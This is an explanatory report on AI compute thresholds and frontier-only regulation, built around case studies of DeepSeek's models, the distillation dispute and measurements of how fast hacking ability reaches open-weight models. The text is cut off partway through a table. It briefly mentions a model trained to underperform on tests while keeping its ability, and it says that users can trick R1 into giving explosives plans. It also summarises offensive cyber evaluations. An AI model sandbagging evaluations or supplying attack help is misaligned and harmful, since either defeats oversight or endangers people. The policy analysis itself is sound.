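# Risks missed by AI oversight that covers only frontier models

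## How frontier-only rules decide which models to cover

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence usually do it in tiers, with light duties for many models and heavy duties for a few. They have to sort the models before anyone has studied them closely, so they use a trigger, which is a measurable fact that brings a model, a developer or a use under a rule. Road laws similarly require a special licence to drive a lorry above a certain weight, whatever its load and however careful the driver. The most common trigger for AI models is the amount of computation used in training. Some laws add or substitute test results, company revenue or the number of users.

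Frontier-only oversight reserves heavy duties for frontier models, the ones at or near the highest general capability of their time. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, for example, a developer in the strictest tier must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

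A developer whose model falls just below the threshold has far fewer obligations. It must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Free and open-source models below the threshold are exempt even from the documentation commitments in the code of practice that accompanies the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The rules also do not require testing for general-purpose models below the threshold, although testing is how developers find out that a model can do something dangerous.

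### The vocabulary

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. A model is closed if its developer keeps the parameters on its own machines and lets people use the model only through an interface, as with the models behind ChatGPT. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download, run and modify. A student can copy one onto a laptop and use it offline.

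Training starts with one very large run, called pre-training, and all later training counts as post-training. One kind of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a developer might train a finished model on thousands of puzzles and reward right answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A dental practice might fine-tune a downloaded model on its old emails to draft replies in its house style. In distillation, the training data come from a stronger model. For instance, a company could give an expensive model a million school maths problems and train a cheaper one on the worked answers.

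Running a model also takes computation, called inference compute. Letting a model work on a tax question for ten minutes instead of ten seconds uses more of it and often produces a better answer from the same parameters. An agent scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, a travel assistant's scaffold might let the model search for flights, keep track of the budget and try again when a booking fails. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Tests that make little effort at elicitation can miss some of what a model can do.

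Diffusion lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model can first plan a week's meals around three allergies in January, and an open-weight model can first do so in September, the lag is eight months. Reach is the number of people or businesses a model affects. A mediocre translation model that comes with every new phone has more reach than an excellent one used only in a laboratory.

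### Counting training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of such steps that went into training a model. For the language models in use today a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Only active parameters count because many recent models process each token with just some of their parameters, and the idle ones add no computation.

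The 6 in the formula is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then traces the prediction error backwards through the model, which takes four more. Two of these calculate how the error depends on the numbers that came into each layer, so that the correction can reach earlier layers. The other two calculate how the error depends on the parameter itself, so that the parameter can be adjusted. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, mainly for comparing tokens with one another in long texts.

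Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, on 20 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% below the European threshold of 10^25. With the same data, the model would reach the threshold at about 83 billion active parameters. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed.

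Sources differ on which operations to count. A recital of the EU Act (an explanatory passage at its front) counts all the computation a developer uses to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They note that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that recounting after every small change would burden everyone. Even 14% would not change the outcome for the invented model, since it brings the total to 6.8 × 10^24. But Heim and Koessler's figures date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, so the choice of method probably matters more now.

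### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in full at ai-act-law.eu), a model can enter the strict tier, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", by having "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

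The Commission can also add a model of any size to the European tier if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models already covered. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII, which range from parameter counts to numbers of users. The law therefore allows the tier to include models below the compute threshold, but Heim and Koessler thought the threshold might matter most in the near term because it is the most concretely defined route into the tier.

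Article 51 also tasks the Commission with amending the threshold as technology advances. It can do so by delegated act, which lets it amend or add to the non-essential parts of an EU law. The text mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may rest on a confusion, because cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 operations but do not make a model trained with that much compute more capable.

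Which way the threshold should move depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on this for two Washington research centres, say it can mean either the models at the cutting edge, a group that changes every few months, or all models above some level of risk, a group that only grows. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, which fits the first sense and creates pressure to raise the threshold. The drafters of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall in the strict tier, and they warned in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop fitting that purpose. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that by February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's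 priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

Raising the threshold would let the Commission concentrate on the newest models, but it would also release older ones from the strict tier even though their capabilities had not changed. If those capabilities were dangerous enough to justify testing in 2024, the case for dropping the models has to be that society has since learned to cope with those capabilities or that the original worry was mistaken. Heim and Koessler accept both as possible reasons, but the release of a stronger model doesn't establish either one.

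The European Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models by the summer of 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, cites Epoch's count of at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP at about the same time.

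### Lines drawn elsewhere

American thresholds are ten times higher than the European one. President Biden set the first in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on taking office (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*). By July 2024, no model had officially reached the order's general threshold. Sexton gives the California and New York thresholds, and Heim and Koessler mention an early Chinese draft.

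| Rule | Compute line | What a model above it brings |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, no longer in force) | 10^26 operations | Notice to the government, plus reports on the security of the weights and on test results |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports, transparency reports with risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Broadly the same as California |
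| China, early draft of an AI law | Compute is one criterion among several for "critical AI" | Heightened safety and security measures |

At 2024 prices, the computation for a training run cost roughly $7 million at the European threshold and $70 million at the American one. These are Heim and Koessler's deliberately low estimates, which leave out staff and experiments. Sexton points out that the two state laws also have no explicit counterpart to the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, so their coverage of a model depends entirely on the compute threshold. The hypothetical model above would need almost seventeen times its computation to reach the threshold in either state law.

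### Compute as a first filter

The argument for using training compute, though it is a blunt measure, begins with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models of a given type make fewer prediction errors as their training compute grows. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more ways to do harm. Training compute is therefore an indirect indicator of danger, and Heim and Koessler argue that its practical merits make up for its indirectness.

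Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from hardware records, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, because the formula needs only the planned model size and amount of data, whereas a test of ability requires a model to test. The early estimate allows time for precautions during training, such as guarding the weights against theft.

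A compute threshold is also harder to evade than one based on test scores. A developer can train its model to do badly on a test while keeping the underlying ability, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Toner and Fist are less confident that compute thresholds are hard to evade. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and customers responded by splitting large payments into small ones. AI companies would have a similar incentive to be inventive about what counts as one training run. Both points seem right, and the second matters more as a larger share of the work happens after pre-training.

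Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold also spares start-ups, universities and hobbyists without the need for a specific exemption. It keeps the regulator's work manageable too, since a few dozen specialists can get to know ten companies well but not every team that fine-tunes a downloaded model.

Another argument for frontier-only rules is that new dangers may appear first in the largest models. Some abilities emerge abruptly as models grow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If such jumps tend to happen in the largest models, watching those models gives society time to prepare its defences before the abilities spread. This may be the best reason for frontier-only rules, but its strength depends on the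 diffusion lag, because two years' warning is much more useful than two months'.

Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which are unrelated to the size of a training run. So they want the threshold to be an initial filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. For example, rules on hiring should address discrimination in hiring, and copyright rules should apply to every general-purpose model.

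Using a threshold as a first filter is sensible, but it corrects only one of two possible mistakes. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, testing shows that it is harmless and the developer can ask for relief from the rules. The rules don't trigger testing for a dangerous model below the threshold, so that mistake is found only if an outsider happens to examine the model. The European Commission can designate such a model for coverage, but this depends on evidence that the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to produce.

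### How a risk can fall outside the line

As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold can miss capable models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later, far below an unchanged threshold. Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover many more small developers, whom it was meant to exclude. Heim and Koessler see arguments both for raising the threshold and for lowering it.

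A model can also change after its training compute has been counted. Research that Heim and Koessler draw on found that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for a small fraction of the cost. They reply that large models gain from the same techniques, so small ones are unlikely to overtake them. But a weaker model could still become capable enough to do damage without overtaking the strongest. The person who modifies it may have no connection with the original developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification legally creates a new model, and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the original training compute.

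Better software around a model raises its performance without changing its parameter count. Sexton gives the examples of OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, which rules written for models do not cover because they are agent systems rather than frontier models.

Specialised models are small by nature. Toner and Fist list advanced versions of tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the systems that could pose serious risks and that definitions of the frontier handle badly. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. The 2023 US executive order accordingly set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

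Many of the duties are hard to apply to openly released models because they depend on the developer staying in control. A company can monitor how people use a closed model, repair it or switch it off, but it can do none of these things once the weights are on thousands of private computers. The White House's voluntary framework of 2026 excludes open-weight models. Compute thresholds are attractive because large amounts of compute are expensive, but this also leaves small firms out. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers above a revenue line. Yet a small company's model can be as capable as a large one's, and the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years in the figures Heim and Koessler use.

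Finally, a model can cause some kinds of harm without exceptional ability if it is widely used. Toner and Fist give algorithmic discrimination and disinformation as examples, and Sexton adds scams, deepfakes and intimate images made without consent. A screening tool that wrongly rejects one job applicant in fifty does little harm in a single office, but if ten thousand employers use it, the same error rate keeps a great many people out of work, even though the tool's training compute hasn't changed.

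## DeepSeek-V3 and R1, trained below the European threshold

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that did about as well as the best closed chatbots of the time on many tests. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had introduced the previous autumn. Both DeepSeek models are old by late-2026 standards, but they remain the clearest test of a fixed compute threshold because neither used enough compute to enter the EU's strict tier automatically.

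According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives its training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. DeepSeek's published chip hours fit this figure. Training took about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. This is about a third of the chip's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large run.

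R1 started from V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra training at 147,000 chip hours, about 5% of what V3 took. Even if each of those hours involved as much arithmetic as an hour of V3's training, R1's total, including the base model, would be only 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models are well below the European threshold, with or without post-training.

### How good the two models were

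DeepSeek tested its models against the closed ones on about twenty benchmarks. These five show the spread, with scores in percent:

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
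| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 scored far higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, between them in science and software, and below both on obscure facts. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and software but did much worse on factual questions. Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, and they admit that their filter for test questions in the training data could not catch paraphrases. Still, their results were consistent with an outside ranking, Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model, after the site adjusted for the style of the answers.

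OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twelve times V3's. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is downloadable like V3 and allows a firmer comparison because Meta published its figures. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it took 11 times as many chip hours to train as V3, and its training compute was well above 10^25 FLOP. V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests, yet a threshold of 10^25 FLOP puts only the Llama model in the strict tier.

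Good scores in mathematics do not make a model dangerous, and nothing suggests that R1 caused a catastrophe. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o. DeepSeek adds a filter on its own service, which checks each conversation against a keyword list and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without this filter, and Guo and colleagues only recommend building a similar one.

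### Where the savings came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of which are not used for any given token. Nearly every layer contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and one further expert that handles every token. A small trained component, the router, scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same data. That is six times the European threshold and about eighteen times what V3 needed. The dense model would probably have been better, but V3 was still good enough to compete with the best models.

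DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which lets a chip do more operations per second and move less data. To keep rounding errors from building up, it scaled the numbers in small blocks and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. The 8-bit format saves time and money but doesn't reduce the FLOP count, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 16-bit numbers does. At $2 per chip hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. The sparse design kept V3 under the European threshold, and the 8-bit arithmetic let more companies afford to train such a model.

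R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek took V3's base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format, and nobody supplied worked solutions. The training method then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

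advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

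After 10,400 rounds of this, the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use, where a training threshold doesn't count it. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company fine-tuned the base model on readable examples and ran further reinforcement learning to produce R1. DeepSeek estimates that all the training that turned V3's base model into R1 cost about $294,000.

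One result counts in favour of frontier-only rules. When Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on smaller general models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores barely improved, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more made large gains. If developing new abilities requires starting from a large model, regulators are right to watch large models. But DeepSeek then found a way to give small models the same ability using little compute.

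### Six small models taught by R1

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 worked examples, going through the set two or three times. Three quarters of the examples were reasoning problems. For each of these, DeepSeek had a version of R1 from late in training write several solutions, and kept only the correct ones. The other examples covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the six models.

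| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
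| *For comparison: GPT-4o* | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| *For comparison: R1* | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest of these models fits on a phone, and it scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. It did much worse than GPT-4o in science and coding, so its advantage was narrow. The 32-billion-parameter model is more worrying for a compute threshold, since it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed and came within about ten points of R1. When DeepSeek instead gave a Qwen model of that size a long course of reinforcement learning, it reached only 47.0 on AIME. Training on R1's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning on the smaller model and took far less compute.

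Distillation took little compute, by an estimate based on the published numbers. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them three times needs 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^10) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. Forty A100 chips running at a third of their rated speed would finish in about a week. The total stays small even if it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which a recital of the EU Act counts. A model of R1's size needs around 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate 4.3 billion tokens, and several times that if the solutions DeepSeek discarded are included. Training the teacher took far more compute, but that counts toward another model's total.

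### The dispute over American outputs

DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher for these six. Whether V3 and R1 learned from American models is disputed. Guo and colleagues write that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such answers in the last stage of pre-training. To counter the suspicion that R1's reasoning was copied, they also applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 existed. It reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Qwen's own finished version. This shows that a model can learn to reason this way without a teacher, though the gain was far smaller than R1's.

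American companies made their most specific accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

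Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and many of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful data for training a reasoning model. The metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within a day. These details are hard to explain as ordinary customer use. But Anthropic holds the raw records, competes with the firms it accuses, and openly supports export controls against China.

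The US government made similar accusations. In April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned of Chinese campaigns to copy American capabilities cheaply, and added that copying can strip out safeguards (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy (quoted in SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024, which is around when V3 was released. At the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

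Beijing rejects all of this, but its ministries responded differently the day after the advisory. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training on the outputs of Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation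 is a normal method and says it uses it on its own models, so the dispute is over permission and fraudulent accounts.

It is unclear how much American models contributed to V3 and R1. Anthropic did not link DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to either model. Its later counts were much larger. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which gives these figures, points out that they do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. But the quantities are large enough to matter, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to greatly improve its six small models.

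A strong model can end up below a compute threshold whether its developers designed it efficiently or copied other models, but the difference affects what a government can do. If copying is the main route, closed developers can slow it down, and rules for frontier companies could require them to, whereas no comparable measure would have stopped DeepSeek from designing a sparse model. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99% less data to collect.

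### A fixed line ages in both directions

V3's savings are part of a longer trend that lets developers train increasingly capable models below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed to reach a given level of ability every nine months, the pace given earlier, matching V3 two years after its release would take only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

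As developers keep spending more, unexceptional models cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning tried to forecast how many will. They assume that the world's computation for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed estimate (3.4) and the faster growth seen from 2017 to 2023 (6.3). They assign 40% of this computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide each year's training computation among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in recent years. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total. Within each size class, they draw models at random until the computation is used up, and they repeat this many times.

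| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Each year in the forecast also adds more models than the year before. Regulators will not have to supervise all of them, because some will never reach the European or American market. The forecast also probably misses some smaller models, because its database covers only notable ones. It assumes that most compute will keep going into the largest runs, and its data end a year before V3. Even at the lower end of the forecast, a threshold of 10^25 will no longer single out frontier models by 2028. The American threshold of 10^26 would by then cover more models than the European one did in 2025.

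As an alternative, Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. It captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, because the total budget and the largest run grow together. The number of large runs in a year depends on the largest run's share of that budget, which has no clear trend. The 90% interval is wide, from 6 to 35, but a regulator could plan its staffing around it, which is hard to do with a count that grows fivefold in under four years.

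A threshold tied to the largest training run would not have caught V3, however. The largest run in the data up to the end of 2024 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would have been a tenth of that, 5 × 10^24, and V3 used 3.3 × 10^24. Tying the threshold to the frontier keeps the oversight workload steady, but every larger run since then would have raised the threshold and exempted more models.

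### Whether to keep thresholds at all

Some critics conclude that compute is the wrong thing to measure. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. She wanted thresholds that adjust to the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposed regulating the largest developers as companies instead of classifying their models. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked in 2024 whether the law should be based on a model's cost and computation at all or on its actual risks.

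Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from around the same time, replies that somebody has to decide which models to test for those risks. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on harmless systems. User numbers cannot replace thresholds because they are known only after release, when it may be too late. The essay defends thresholds only as a way to catch dangerous abilities the first time they appear.

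V3 and R1 weaken this defence less than one might expect. OpenAI's o1 reasoned in the same way before R1 did, and regulators who had studied it could have learned what was coming. They would have had little time, though, since R1 followed o1's introduction by about four months. The lag has been measured more carefully for hacking ability. The defence also explicitly leaves open the main question for anyone worried about a model like R1, which is whether thresholds should later rise with the frontier or fall to cover smaller models as they gain dangerous abilities.

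The essay suggests two possible fixes for models like o1 and R1, which are to count reinforcement learning compute too or to add a clause for models with abilities similar to those above the threshold. Counting reinforcement learning would not have changed R1's status, as the 5% figure shows. The added clause would have, though the essay calls it "a bit of a fudge". European law already has such a clause, which lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. Combining a compute threshold with designation seems better than using either alone. The threshold would move to keep the workload from automatic coverage manageable, and the Commission would need to actually use its designation power, backed by routine tests of the strongest models below the threshold.

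By April 2026 the Commission had neither changed the threshold nor committed to changing it, although Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission's priorities for the year included the threshold review mentioned earlier. But according to LexisNexis's summary, the same list placed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, perhaps only temporarily. Those criteria guide the designation of models that fall below the compute threshold.

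## How quickly hacking ability reached GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The four months between o1 and R1 are one example of the diffusion lag. There are several measurements of the lag for hacking, and most of the recent ones concern two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the first in June 2026 and the second in August.

The lag is the difference between two dates:

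diffusion lag = release date of the open model − earliest release date of a closed model with the same score

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of short hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, according to data from Epoch AI. GLM-5.2 followed 131 days (4.3 months) later, on 16 June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's AI testing centre. In a longer test that involved breaking through a whole network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025. By that test the lag is 204 days (6.7 months), more than two months longer.

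### Four to seven months in the British tests

Both comparisons come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking ability of advanced models since 2023. AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it was released.

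AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 call for three to ten years' experience, and eight call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens for each, and the same closed models were the nearest matches.

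The longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than seven months, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 but not V4-Pro.

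In unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have shrunk since then, though the newer figure is based mostly on one model. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It puts less weight on the network test because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model gets stuck in a network, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds in one might fail against a well-protected company.

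Measuring the lag in months leaves out the difference in price. At list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Many attempts with a weaker model may be more useful to a criminal than one attempt with a stronger model, at least against targets where a failed attempt carries no penalty.

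### American tests and the matter of refusals

CAISI reached nearly the same conclusion by a different method. It combined results from several tests into one scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, a lag of four months. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, a lag of six months.

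The individual scores, in percent, show how much depends on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
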